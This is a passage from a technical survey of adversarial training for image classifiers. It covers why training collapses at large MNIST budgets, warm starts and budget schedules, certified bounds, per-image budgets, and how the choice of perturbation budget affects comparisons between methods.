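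When the line started at weights already trained at a budget of 0.3, the curve was close to convex. The loss at that original budget also stayed low along the line, so the further training seems to have stayed among weights that were already robust.

The plot at 0.4 is hard to interpret because Shaeiri and colleagues do not say which run supplied its end point. Training from random starts did not produce a robust network at that budget, so if the end point came from one of those runs, the line leads to a poor solution. If it came from a warm start, the line joins a random network to a solution that training from random starts did not reach.

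A non-convex curve can also stay flat and then fall without ever rising, so it need not contain a barrier. In a four-layer ReLU network without biases whose initial weights are close to zero, the weights halfway along the line are about half their final values in each layer, so the output is only about a sixteenth of its final size. The loss can therefore stay near 2.3 over much of the line even if nothing obstructs training. *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022) is about flat stretches of this kind.

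Even a real barrier on the line might not matter, because gradient descent can go around it. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) varied the data, initialization, optimizer and architecture in ordinary training. The shape of the curve did not indicate how test accuracy changed, and they doubt that barriers necessarily reflect how well optimization succeeds. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) found that loss can also fall steadily from a starting point to the solution of an unrelated run. The line therefore reveals little about the route training takes.

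Shaeiri and colleagues also plotted how much the loss and the weights changed from one epoch to the next, and concluded that adversarial training had converged. But these plots cannot distinguish a network that has found a good solution from a stalled or dead one, because both would change little between epochs.

### Does an untrained network behave like a linear classifier?

An untrained deep network has small weights and may respond almost linearly to its input. As in the single-pixel example, it could then stay near a constant output because, under attack, every useful weight would add more to the loss than it removes. This is only a hypothesis. Liu and colleagues note the resemblance to their linear theorem, but the theorem does not apply to deep networks.

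The losses measured at random weights allow a rough check. If the response is nearly linear and the attack has a small effect, the loss should rise in proportion to the budget.

| Data set | Budget | Rise in loss caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 2/255 | 0.0010 |
| CIFAR10 | 4/255 | 0.0019 |
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 0.0037 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.0385 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.0395 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.0400 |
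| MNIST | 0.4 | 0.0403 |

The CIFAR10 figures fit a linear response well, but the MNIST figures do not. Quadrupling the MNIST budget increased the attack's effect by only 5%. Liu and colleagues collected these figures to compare the overall scale of the loss, and differences between the random networks could have affected them. Still, the figures don't support the hypothesis at the budgets where MNIST training fails.

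The hypothesis also has trouble explaining the effect of the learning rate. The linear threshold depends only on the images, but the LeNet's success at a budget of 0.4 also depended on the learning rate. A nearly linear phase could explain why learning starts slowly, since each pixel offers less gain as the budget approaches its threshold, but it would not explain why only some runs escape constant predictions.

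*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) proves that sufficiently wide networks can escape the constant state. On well-separated data, adversarial training of a two-layer ReLU network from random weights can reach any chosen positive adversarial loss. The required width and number of steps grow polynomially with the number of pixels and with the number of images divided by the target loss. With 784 pixels and 60,000 images, the guarantee may require a network much wider than any in the MNIST experiments.

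A more direct test would be to record which pixels gain influence in the first few hundred updates. In the linear case, a pixel is useful only if its highest and lowest class means differ by more than 2ε, which is 0.8 at a budget of 0.4. If a network starts to use pixels below this threshold while its output is still nearly constant, the linear explanation is wrong.

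## Training at large budgets by starting with small ones

One can test whether the optimizer causes collapse by keeping the images, the network and the final budget fixed and changing only how training reaches that budget. If training then succeeds, the other two possible causes, the images and the model class, are ruled out. Two methods work on MNIST at ε = 0.4. A warm start begins training at 0.4 from weights trained at a smaller budget, and a budget schedule raises ε step by step within a single run.

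### Warm starts

Shaeiri and colleagues trained their network for 30 epochs at a budget of 0.3, where it learns easily from random weights. They then raised the budget to 0.4 and trained for five more epochs with the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size. The adversarial loss fell lower than in any run that started from random weights at 0.4. The table compares the resulting network with the original 0.3 network and with one trained on a budget schedule, all tested against 200-step PGD.

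| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 only | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| 0.3, then five epochs at 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Budget raised by 0.01 per epoch, from 0 to 0.4 | 98% | 95% | 91% |

The extra training did not reduce clean accuracy, and it improved robustness at 0.3. It took about 2,300 weight updates, far fewer than most of the failed runs used. A second warm start, from 0.35 to 0.45, also lowered the loss, although Shaeiri and colleagues report no accuracy for it.

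The starting weights have to be robust already. Warm starts from a network trained on clean digits failed, so knowing how to recognize digits is not enough. The earlier single-pixel example, in which the hidden layer applies a ramp with an adjustable setting c, suggests why. With clipping, and for budgets above c, a small output weight on this pixel lowers the adversarial loss only if

ε < 0.375 + c/4

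Nothing in training on clean images favors the ramp, so c is near 0 and the limit is 0.375. At ε = 0.4 the attack makes the pixel harmful, and training tends to shrink its weight before the ramp can form. A network trained at 0.3 may have c = 0.3, which raises the limit to 0.45, so the pixel is still useful at 0.4 and training can keep adjusting the ramp. Real networks combine hundreds of pixels, so this example is only illustrative, but it shows how starting from a network trained at 0.3 could succeed when starting from clean weights fails.

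Liu and colleagues found other evidence that the starting point matters more at large budgets. They trained pairs of networks from different random weights, then searched for a curved path between each pair's trained weights along which the loss stayed low. Such paths were easy to find after ordinary training or adversarial training at a small budget. At larger budgets, the best paths they found passed through weights that performed worse. Good solutions therefore seem more isolated from each other at large budgets, which would make it harder to reach one from an arbitrary starting point.

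### A false success at 0.5

Shaeiri and colleagues also used a warm start to train the network described earlier, which seemed to keep 80% accuracy at ε = 0.5, far above the 11.35% limit set by the grey-square attack. A PGD attack with 1,000 steps and a step size of 0.01 instead of 0.05 lowered its accuracy to 30%.

Shaeiri and colleagues then replaced the sign of the gradient with the gradient itself, multiplied by a step size of 50,000, and ran 2,000 steps. Accuracy fell to between 14% and 20%, which is still above the theoretical limit. Using the sign changes every pixel by the same amount at each step, however small its gradient, whereas using the gradient concentrates the change on the pixels that affect the loss most.

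Neither attack had much effect on the network trained at 0.4. The two networks also differed in plots of the loss around individual test images, which were smooth for most images at 0.4 but showed signs of gradient masking at 0.5.

Several standard checks, however, failed to expose the problem. Shaeiri and colleagues ran them on both networks and found no significant loss of accuracy in either:

- ten random restarts of the training attack;
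- 2,000 steps of the training attack at its original step size;
- attacks aimed at each possible wrong digit;
- adversarial images made for other networks;
- ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, at its default settings;
- 100 million random perturbations per image, each moving every pixel up or down by the full ε.

A network with almost no real robustness passed all of these tests, so passing them is weak evidence for the 0.4 network too. For a purely black-and-white digit at ε = 0.5, one of the perturbations that the random search draws from produces the grey square, but the chance of drawing it is 1 in 2⁷⁸⁴ per attempt, because all 784 random choices must come out right. Testing the network directly on the grey square would have settled the question with a single image.

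The 90% accuracy figure at 0.4 rests mainly on the fine-step and raw-gradient attacks. It may be too high, because Shaeiri and colleagues did not use Square Attack, which found many more errors than PGD in the LeNets of Liu and colleagues. But the accuracy would have to fall by almost 80 points to match a constant classifier.

Shaeiri and colleagues repeated the warm start from 0.3 to 0.5 with a better training attack, which used 200 steps of size 0.005. The final training loss rose from 0.6 to 1.2, and accuracy under that attack fell from 80% to 30%. Even the original, weaker attack now succeeded against the network. They suspect that a sufficiently accurate attack would make training at 0.5 impossible. This is consistent with the theory, because a loss of 1.2 is still far below the minimum of 2.301 for this budget.

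### Raising the budget during training

The schedule in the table above starts from random weights with no attack and adds 0.01 to the budget after each epoch, so it reaches 0.4 after 40 epochs. Shaeiri and colleagues call it iterative adversarial training. They also propose finding the largest workable budget by raising ε until the training loss suddenly jumps. Since the loss at 0.5 stayed low only because the attack was weak, this rule needs a strong attack to be reliable.

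Liu and colleagues studied two smoother schedules. Let d be the current epoch and D the length of the warm-up period. The linear schedule is

ε_lin(d) = (ε_max − ε_min) · d/D + ε_min

and the cosine schedule is

ε_cos(d) = ½ (1 − cos(πd/D)) · (ε_max − ε_min) + ε_min

When either formula gives a budget above the target, training uses the target instead. On MNIST, the target was 0.4, ε_min was 0, and ε_max was 0.8 for the linear schedule and 0.6 for the cosine schedule. Because ε_max is above the target, the budget reaches 0.4 before training ends and stays there.

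If D is the full 100 epochs of the MNIST runs, the linear schedule gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 at epoch 25. The cosine schedule starts slowly, so it gives only ½ × (1 − 0.707) × 0.6 = 0.088.

| Epoch | Linear budget | Cosine budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.015 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.088 |
| 40 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 61 and later | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Liu and colleagues compared these schedules with a constant budget on the wide LeNet, which learns at ε = 0.4 with or without a schedule. The figures are mean test errors at ε = 0.4, with standard deviations across runs.

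| Test | Constant budget | Linear schedule | Cosine schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1.56% ± 0.17 | 1.06% ± 0.06 | 1.08% ± 0.02 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 8.58% ± 0.89 | 6.69% ± 0.59 | 6.64% ± 0.70 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.86% ± 1.43 | 8.79% ± 1.16 | 8.46% ± 0.82 |
| AutoPGD, cross-entropy loss | 15.18% ± 1.55 | 13.91% ± 1.50 | 14.36% ± 1.34 |
| Square Attack | 19.58% ± 0.45 | 17.05% ± 0.47 | 16.78% ± 0.25 |

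Networks trained with either schedule had lower errors in every test than those trained at a constant budget, although they trained at the full budget for only about 40 or 50 of the 100 epochs. The improvement under AutoPGD is smaller than the variation between runs, but under Square Attack it is at least five times the standard deviation. The scheduled networks also needed less computation, because Liu and colleagues set the number of PGD steps to ε/0.01 + 10, which averages about 40 per update under the linear schedule and 50 at a constant budget.

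The network in this comparison avoids collapse even at a constant budget, so the comparison measures only how much a schedule improves it. The narrow LeNets are a better test of what causes collapse, because they failed at a constant 0.4 but learned under both schedules. The architecture, optimizer and learning rate were the same, and Liu and colleagues had chosen the learning rate that worked best for constant budgets. They mention pruning as further evidence that small networks have enough capacity, because researchers have produced small robust networks by removing weights from large ones, even where a small network is hard to train directly.

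If dead layers cause these failures, as Liu and colleagues suspect, a schedule could help by protecting useful filters while they form. At a small budget, a filter that responds to a stroke does more good than harm, so training should keep it. By the time the budget reaches 0.4, the filter may have developed a threshold that blocks most of the attack. Counting dead units throughout scheduled and constant-budget runs would show whether this happens.

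The learning-rate warm-up described earlier is less effective than a budget schedule. Some warm-up runs failed at the higher rates, and even at the best final rate, 0.0001, the error was higher than with a budget schedule. The budget schedules also worked over a wider range of constant learning rates, speeding up training at low rates and preventing divergence at high ones. Small early steps are therefore not enough to remove the early stall, and the size of the attack matters separately.

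### Schedules on colour photographs

*MMA Training* (2018), by Ding, Sharma and colleagues, had already used a linear schedule on CIFAR10, called PGD with Linear Scaling, which raises the budget from zero to the target. Training failed at a constant budget of 24/255, three times the usual CIFAR10 budget, but succeeded with the schedule.

The work explains the benefit in terms of margins, where an image's margin is its distance from the decision boundary. When the budget is smaller than the margin, reducing the adversarial loss raises a lower bound on the margin, which pushes the boundary away from the image. When the budget is larger, reducing the loss raises only an upper bound, so the boundary may not move away. A new network has small margins, so a large budget exceeds nearly all of them from the first update. A budget that grows with the margins avoids this.

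Schedules do not always help on CIFAR10. Shaeiri and colleagues tried several linear and exponential ones, and the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted. Their warm start did work. A network trained at 8/255 and then at 16/255 had 32% robust accuracy at 16/255, compared with 18% for a network trained only at 8/255. Liu and colleagues obtained modest gains with schedules at 8/255, a budget at which constant-budget training also works. In some of those runs, they reset the budget and learning rate twice and combined the predictions of the three resulting networks, a method they call periodic adversarial scheduling. This improved robust accuracy further, partly because it used three networks instead of one.

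### Certificates at 0.4

All the successes so far depend on attacks, which can miss perturbations. Certified training instead calculates a guaranteed upper bound on the adversarial loss. If that bound is well below the constant classifier's loss of 2.301 at ε = 0.4, a better solution exists.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest such method. It replaces each number in the network with a range:

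1. Each pixel x becomes the interval from x − ε to x + ε, clipped to the range from 0 to 1.
2. For each unit in the next layer, the lower limit combines positive weights with the lower limits of their inputs and negative weights with the upper limits. The upper limit does the reverse.
3. A ReLU sets any negative limit to zero.
4. After the last layer, the image has a certificate if the lowest possible score of the correct digit is higher than the highest possible score of every other digit.

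Training minimizes the cross-entropy at these worst-case scores, but the intervals can grow quickly. A unit with 100 inputs and weights of size 0.1 has an interval ten times as wide as those of its inputs, and each layer may widen it again. In an untrained network at a large budget, the bound can therefore be far above the true adversarial loss, while a constant classifier's bound equals its loss. This favors a constant output even more strongly than ordinary adversarial training does, so the method relies on a ramp-up, a budget schedule that begins at zero.

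How a network computes a function affects whether intervals can certify it. Consider again the ReLU ramp that removes the attack from black and white pixels. At ε = 0.4 its original formula is

( ReLU(x − 0.4) − ReLU(x − 0.6) ) / 0.2

An attacked white pixel lies between 0.6 and 1, so the ramp always returns 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the two units separately, at 0.2 to 0.6 and 0 to 0.4, and concludes that the output lies anywhere between −1 and 3. But the same function can also be written with one unit feeding the other:

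1 − ReLU( 1 − ReLU(x − 0.4) / 0.2 )

For the white pixel, the inner expression divided by 0.2 lies between 1 and 3. Subtracting it from 1 gives a value between −2 and 0, which the outer ReLU turns into 0, so the output is exactly 1. For a black pixel the output is exactly 0. A network that starts with this second version has a certificate at 0.4 for every purely black-and-white image it classifies correctly, so its certified accuracy on such images equals its clean accuracy. Useful networks with certificates therefore exist at this budget. Real MNIST digits are harder to certify because they contain grey pixels, whose intervals remain wide after the ramp.

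Training finds such solutions for real digits as well. In 2018 Gowal and colleagues trained convolutional networks with interval bounds, raising the budget linearly from zero early in the run, and certified about 85% of the MNIST test images at ε = 0.4. This is a lower limit on robust accuracy, and it exceeds the upper limit of 83% that Square Attack gave for the scheduled LeNets. The certified network is therefore more robust at this budget, even though it was trained on a looser version of the loss.

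Certified training can stall at much smaller budgets. A small convolutional network trained with a tighter method, based on linear bounds for the ReLU units, failed to converge on MNIST at ε = 0.1 from some random seeds. All of those seeds converged when the budget started at 0.05 and rose in equal steps to 0.1 over the first 50 of 100 epochs. The comparison is unusually clean because the images, network and random seed were the same. Liu and colleagues chose not to use certified methods, noting that these are unstable, slow or limited to certain networks, and that they lower clean accuracy considerably.

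### A separate budget for each image

A schedule gives every image the same budget at any moment, but the network can handle a larger budget on some images sooner than on others. *MMA Training* therefore uses each image's margin as its budget. For a correctly classified image, the method looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary and minimizes the loss there, which pushes the boundary away from the image. For a misclassified image, it minimizes the clean loss. An untrained network misclassifies about nine digits in ten, so most images would not be attacked at first, and the budgets would grow only as the network learned.

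In *CAT* (customized adversarial training), Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) use a rule that takes less computation. Each image i starts with a budget εᵢ = 0. Whenever the image comes up in training, the program attacks it with a budget of εᵢ plus a small constant η. If the attack fails, εᵢ rises by η, up to a common maximum. If it succeeds, εᵢ stays the same. The weight update uses the same attacked image, so the rule adds almost no computation. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, η was 0.005 and the maximum was 8/255, or 0.031, so an image that resisted every attack reached the maximum in its seventh epoch.

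They motivate the rule with an example of two classes of points that a straight line can separate with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training at ε = 1 found nearly the best line. At ε = 4 it produced a badly distorted one, because no line can separate the classes with a margin that large. With individual budgets, training found a good line again.

CAT also changes the target labels. An image with a large budget may end up close to another class, where a confident answer would be wrong, so the method mixes the correct label with random class probabilities:

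new label = (1 − cεᵢ) · correct label + cεᵢ · random probabilities

With c = 10, the random part has a weight of 0.31 at the maximum budget. On MNIST, c would have to be much smaller, since c = 10 would give a weight of 4 at εᵢ = 0.4.

When Cheng and colleagues used individual budgets without the new labels, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly improved over ordinary adversarial training, and the new labels alone did not help much either. The combination reached 93.5% clean accuracy and 73.4% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 87.3% and 52.7% for ordinary adversarial training. But its accuracy fell to 61.9% under an attack that compares output scores directly instead of using cross-entropy. This gap of more than 11 points suggests that the softened labels partly masked the gradients. A second version, trained on both kinds of loss, scored 73.2% and 71.7% under the same two attacks. None of the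 tests used a gradient-free attack, so the true improvement is uncertain.

Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, combine individual budgets with a schedule. Their method targets data sets in which only a few images have labels, and it uses another network's predictions as labels for the rest. PGD first finds an attacked image x_pgd within the current maximum budget, which rises during training. The program then moves back towards the original image x:

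x_adv = α · x_pgd + (1 − α) · x, with α between 0 and 1

α scales every pixel change, so α = 0.5 halves the budget. A binary search finds the largest α at which the top class leads the correct class by no more than a chosen amount, ρ. The search needs only a few evaluations of the network and no further attacks. The method recalculates the budgets every epoch, so unlike the budgets in CAT, which never fall, they can shrink if the network becomes less robust.

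These rules would have very different effects on a near-constant classifier on MNIST. Suppose a network always predicts "1". Under CAT's rule, attacks on images of ones always fail, so their budgets rise to the maximum. Every other image is misclassified, so if its budget is still zero, the attack on it is at most η. Almost 89% of the training images would then be nearly clean, and a network without a dead layer should start learning from them. The rule protects less against a late collapse, after most budgets have grown, because budgets cannot decrease.

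The rule that Ye and colleagues use could do the opposite. If all ten probabilities are close to 0.1, the top class leads the correct one by only one or two percentage points. When ρ is larger than that, the rule allows the full attack on every image, and only the rising maximum protects the network early in training. No published MNIST results at large budgets test these predictions for either method.

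With individual budgets, ε is only the maximum budget, whereas ordinary adversarial training applies the same ε to every training image. A low training loss can therefore mean either that the network withstands large attacks or that most training images were never attacked at a large budget. With a maximum of 0.5 on MNIST, such a method could even produce a useful classifier without contradicting the grey-square limit, since the hard images would keep smaller budgets. The distribution of the final εᵢ would show how much robustness the network had learned, but measuring its robust accuracy still requires a test at one fixed budget for all images.

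## Choosing a budget at which methods can be compared

Most comparisons on MNIST use ε = 0.3, largely because earlier ones did. A comparison at any budget can mislead if the attack changes which digit people see, if one of the methods has collapsed, or if all the methods score almost the same.

### How 0.3 became the convention

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who introduced FGSM in 2014, attacked MNIST classifiers at ε = 0.25. They reasoned that a pixel essentially records ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope with changes within a range of width 0.5, and that people can still read the altered digits. In 2017 *Ensemble Adversarial Training* used 0.3, as did Mądry and colleagues, who also released their code and trained networks and held a public contest with 0.3 as the most an attacker could change each pixel. Anyone comparing a new attack or defence with the contest network had to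 use the same limit.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes robustness to such changes on MNIST as a standard benchmark that many researchers considered close to solved. Nine years after the contest, *Adversarial Training without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) still calls 0.3 the conventional ℓ∞ budget for MNIST.

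Early work on certified training mostly used a budget of 0.1, because its guaranteed bounds became too loose at larger budgets. A budget of 0.2 appears mainly as one step in a sweep, as in Sharma and Chen's experiments. Shaeiri and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used 0.4 to study training at large budgets. Johnson and Rim tested ℓ∞ budgets only up to 0.15. They argue that adversarial examples originally caused concern because people could not see the changes, and that the usual budgets are now far too large for the changes to be invisible.

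### Human labels at 0.3 and 0.4

Robust accuracy is meaningful only if the attack leaves the original digit recognizable. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by trying to turn one digit into another within the budget:

1. Take a test image, such as an 8.
2. Slightly rotate and shift training images of other digits, and choose the one that then lies closest to the test image.
3. Use this image as a guide for changing the test image, within the budget.
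4. Show the result to several people. The attack succeeds if more than 70% of them agree on a label other than the original.

The automatic attack used 100 random test images. Tramèr and colleagues also made some of the changes by hand.

| Images | Share that people read as a different digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
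| ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

With 100 images, the standard error of the automatic results is four or five percentage points. The true share of images an attacker could turn into another digit is probably higher than measured, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. Images that people found ambiguous also counted as failed attacks. In an earlier study, in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), 40 people viewed 100 images, half of them unaltered digits and the rest from two kinds of label-changing attack.

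These results are consistent with the distances between MNIST digits, which leave enough room for a robust classifier at ε = 0.3 and, for nearly all images, at 0.4. An attacker can change what people see without reaching a real image of another digit. At ε = 0.4, the attacker can fade the old strokes to 0.6 and brighten new ones to 0.4. Rounding each pixel still recovers the original digit, but people don't read digits by rounding pixels, so they may see a different one.

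A network can therefore score well by the usual measure and still disagree with people. Suppose it withstands every change up to 0.3 on 90% of the test images. If an attacker can turn 26% of the images into another digit within that limit, then at least 26 − 10 = 16% of all test images have an altered version that people see as a different digit but the network still gives the original label.

Tramèr and colleagues found this effect in a certified network with a guaranteed accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. Its labels matched human labels on only 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of those altered by hand. In their tests, more robust networks matched human labels less often. Even networks trained for budgets below 0.1 did worse on these images than undefended networks, so a smaller budget does not remove the problem entirely.

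No choice of ℓ∞ budget can remove the conflict between resisting harmless changes and noticing meaningful ones. For an image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different digit. A slightly shifted copy of x shows the same digit but may lie much further away than ε*(x). A network trained with a budget below ε*(x) may therefore still misread the shifted copy, while one trained with a budget above ε*(x) has to ignore a change that people consider meaningful. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without this conflict is as hard as solving the classification problem, because choosing the nearest labelled image would then give the right answer.

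A change of label is a less serious problem when comparing training methods, since every method has to follow the same rule. A test at 0.4 can still show which method best minimizes the adversarial loss, but it is a poor measure of which network is more reliable by human standards.

### Checking the usual budgets

Besides preserving the label, a good budget should allow a useful robust classifier to exist. Every compared method should also be able to train at that budget, and the methods' scores should be far enough apart to rank. The table applies these criteria to the common budgets, and its last column gives the accuracy from Sharma and Chen's sweep.

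| Budget | Images that attacks turned into another digit | Lowest possible loss on the training images | Training from random weights | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Not measured | 0 | Usually works | 95.5% |
| 0.2 | Not measured | 0 | Usually works | 92.7% |
| 0.3 | 21% to 26% | 0 | Works for large networks, but small ones may collapse | 91.1% |
| 0.4 | 37% to 88% | Close to 0 | Depends on the recipe | 11.35% |
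| 0.5 | Not measured | 2.301 | Cannot give a robust classifier | 11.35% |

None of these budgets is clearly best on every criterion. At 0.5 and above, comparing robust accuracy is meaningless because a constant classifier is already optimal. At 0.4, the result may depend mainly on whether a method avoids collapse. A budget of 0.3 avoids most of these failures, but the attack can change the digit in about a quarter of the images. At smaller budgets that share is no larger, but the methods' scores are also closer together.

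Whether two accuracies are too close to tell apart depends on the size of the test set. With 10,000 images, an accuracy of 99% has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, or 10 images. The uncertainty in a comparison between two networks depends on how many images only one of them classifies correctly. If there are 100 such images and the networks are equally good, their scores will typically differ by about √100 = 10 images, so a lead of five images would be very little evidence that one network is better. This calculation covers only the choice of test images, and retraining with a different random seed adds further variation.

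### How the budget changes a ranking

Johnson and Rim's experiment shows how much a ranking of methods can depend on the budget. Their method adds a penalty to ordinary training and never computes a gradient with respect to the image. For each layer, it measures how much the ReLU units change the layer's values, then passes this change through the remaining layers without their ReLUs. The result is a direction in which the network's output may be sensitive. The method shifts the output by a random multiple of this result and penalizes the network if the shift makes its original prediction less likely. An epoch takes 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 seconds for 40-step PGD training.

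They compared a network trained with this regularizer to an undefended network and to two networks trained with PGD, one using 3 steps and the other 40. They tested all four with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The main tests used a relative ℓ2 budget, which limits the ℓ2 norm of the change to a fraction of the image's norm. An MNIST image has a norm of about 9.2, so a relative budget of 0.15 allows a change of about 1.4.

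| Test budget | Undefended | Regularizer | PGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative ℓ2, 0.010 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| Relative ℓ2, 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| Relative ℓ2, 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| Relative ℓ2, 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |
| ℓ∞, 0.01 | 98.91% | 99.12% | 99.15% | 99.17% |
| ℓ∞, 0.05 | 90.32% | 95.46% | 97.34% | 97.44% |
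| ℓ∞, 0.10 | 25.00% | 70.05% | 86.47% | 88.67% |
| ℓ∞, 0.15 | 0.00% | 12.57% | 38.42% | 47.76% |

The regularizer leads 40-step PGD by seven images at a relative ℓ2 budget of 0.010 but trails it by 15.70 percentage points at 0.150. Johnson and Rim conclude that the regularizer matches 40-step training up to a budget of 0.012 and 3-step training up to 0.020. The result at 0.010 is weak evidence for this, because the undefended network also comes within ten images of the regularizer at that budget. The similarity between the defended networks at 0.020 is stronger evidence, because they are 33 to 39 images ahead of the undefended one.

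Under ℓ∞ attacks, PGD training leads at every budget tested. Its 40-step version beats the regularizer by only 0.05 points at ε = 0.01 but by 35.19 points at 0.15. Johnson and Rim trained the defended networks for a relative ℓ2 budget of 0.075, so the ℓ∞ tests measure how well that training carries over to another norm, not how the regularizer compares with ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training. They are also much harsher, since an ℓ∞ change of 0.15 can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 4.2.

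The networks would look almost equal at a budget of 0.01, very different at 0.15, and almost equally bad at the conventional budget of 0.3. Johnson and Rim report no scores at 0.3 because the networks have no useful accuracy left there.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. A kernel machine classifies an image by its similarity to each training image. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in the same format as MNIST, one type of kernel machine had lower clean accuracy than almost all the other models. But at ε = 40/255 (0.16), it kept 73.4% accuracy without adversarial training, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet.

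The LeNet was trained at a budget of only 16/255, so the test used two and a half times its training budget. Accuracy often falls quickly beyond the training budget, as it did for the MNIST networks trained at 0.3. The KMNIST result shows that the kernel machine is more robust than that LeNet, but not whether it is more robust than a LeNet trained at 40/255.

### The same ε with a weaker attack

Two tests that use the same number for ε may have attacks of very different strengths. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 small fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images. Three were undefended, and the other 45 covered three attacks, five budgets and three random seeds.

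All three attacks take a single step and then clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1. With g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, they add the following changes:

- FGSM: ε · sign(g)
- the ℓ2 attack: ε · g / ‖g‖₂
- the "ℓ∞" attack: ε · g / ‖g‖∞

FGSM and the "ℓ∞" attack used budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, or about 0.008 to 0.125. The ℓ2 budgets ran from 0.125 to 2. Ismalej and colleagues chose these values to follow convention. At ε = 8/255, FGSM lowered the undefended networks' accuracy by 23.2 percentage points, from 89.3% to 66.1%, while the "ℓ∞" attack lowered it by only 5.5 points.

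Ismalej and colleagues also measured the changes that each attack made at this budget, after clipping, averaged over 1,000 test images:

| Measure of the change | FGSM | "ℓ∞" attack |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel | 0.031 | 0.029 |
| ℓ2 norm | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Sum of all pixel changes (ℓ1 norm) | 14.27 | 2.53 |

The largest change to any one pixel is nearly the same, but FGSM changes the image more than five times as much in total. FGSM moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full ε, whereas the "ℓ∞" attack moves only the pixel with the largest gradient that far and the others in proportion to their gradients. Suppose one pixel has a gradient of 1 and 99 others have a gradient of 0.1. To first order, FGSM raises the loss by ε(1 + 9.9) = 10.9ε, while the "ℓ∞" attack raises it by only ε(1 + 0.99) = 1.99ε.

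The "ℓ∞" attack stays within the ℓ∞ budget but uses little of it, so the 5.5-point drop is weak evidence about how robust the network is to ℓ∞ attacks in general.

This matters when each network faces only the attack it trained on. The table shows mean accuracies at the largest budget, 32/255.

| Trained against | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under the "ℓ∞" attack |
|---|---|---|---|
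| Nothing | 89.3% | 3.8% | 51.4% |
| FGSM | 85.9% | 53.3% | 75.6% |
| "ℓ∞" attack | 91.4% | 19.2% | 74.1% |

When both networks are tested against the same attack, the FGSM-trained network has the higher accuracy, whichever of the two attacks is used. The "ℓ∞"-trained network appears more robust when each is tested against its own attack, because it loses 17.3 points and the FGSM-trained network loses 32.6.

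Ismalej and colleagues recommend also measuring how far an attack moves an image's representation inside the network. By this measure, the FGSM-trained networks were the most stable and the "ℓ∞"-trained ones the least stable at the three largest budgets. Ranking the defended networks by the accuracy they lost under FGSM gives the same order at those budgets, so testing every network with the same strong attack would have been enough to correct the ranking here. Ismalej and colleagues also suggest matching attacks by the size of the changes they actually make. That would make comparisons of training attacks more informative, but the final test should still use the strongest available attacks within one stated budget.

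### Reasons for choosing a budget in recent work

A study that uses several data sets often needs more than one budget. *SORA*, which compares fast adversarial training methods, uses ε = 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale images of kidney cells, and 8/255 for its other data sets. The researchers chose the smaller budget to keep the changes hard to see and to avoid changing an image's true class. For the other data sets they followed earlier work.

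Yadav and colleagues trained their ten-class networks at 8/255 on FashionMNIST, 16/255 on KMNIST and 24/255 on QMNIST, a reconstruction of MNIST with more test digits. They list these budgets without giving a reason. In their tests on pairs of KMNIST classes, they trained the neural networks at 16/255 but set the corresponding value for the kernel machines to 20/255. This difference could favor the kernel machines at large test budgets.

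Neither study gives collapse as a reason for its budgets, and Johnson and Rim's argument for small budgets is about visibility. *SORA* does change a different setting because of collapse. One of the competing methods adds a penalty, usually with a weight of 4, but training with this weight collapsed on data sets with many classes, so *SORA* lowers it to 1. Adjusting a competing method until it can learn makes a comparison fairer, and the same should apply to ordinary PGD training on MNIST.

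*SORA* also shows that a method can appear to have a large advantage when its competitors fail. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, it reports 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack for its own method and about 1.9% for each of two recent competitors. Both competitors failed through catastrophic overfitting rather than by producing a constant output, since they kept clean accuracies above 74%. The researchers had used PathMNIST to choose two of their own method's settings, while the competitors mostly kept settings recommended for other data sets. In a separate search, some competitors performed poorly on PathMNIST with all settings tried, and others performed well only with settings that hurt them on other data sets. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the new method works with one group of settings across many data sets, but it is weaker evidence of a 34-point advantage on PathMNIST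 itself.

### How a collapsed baseline flatters a new method

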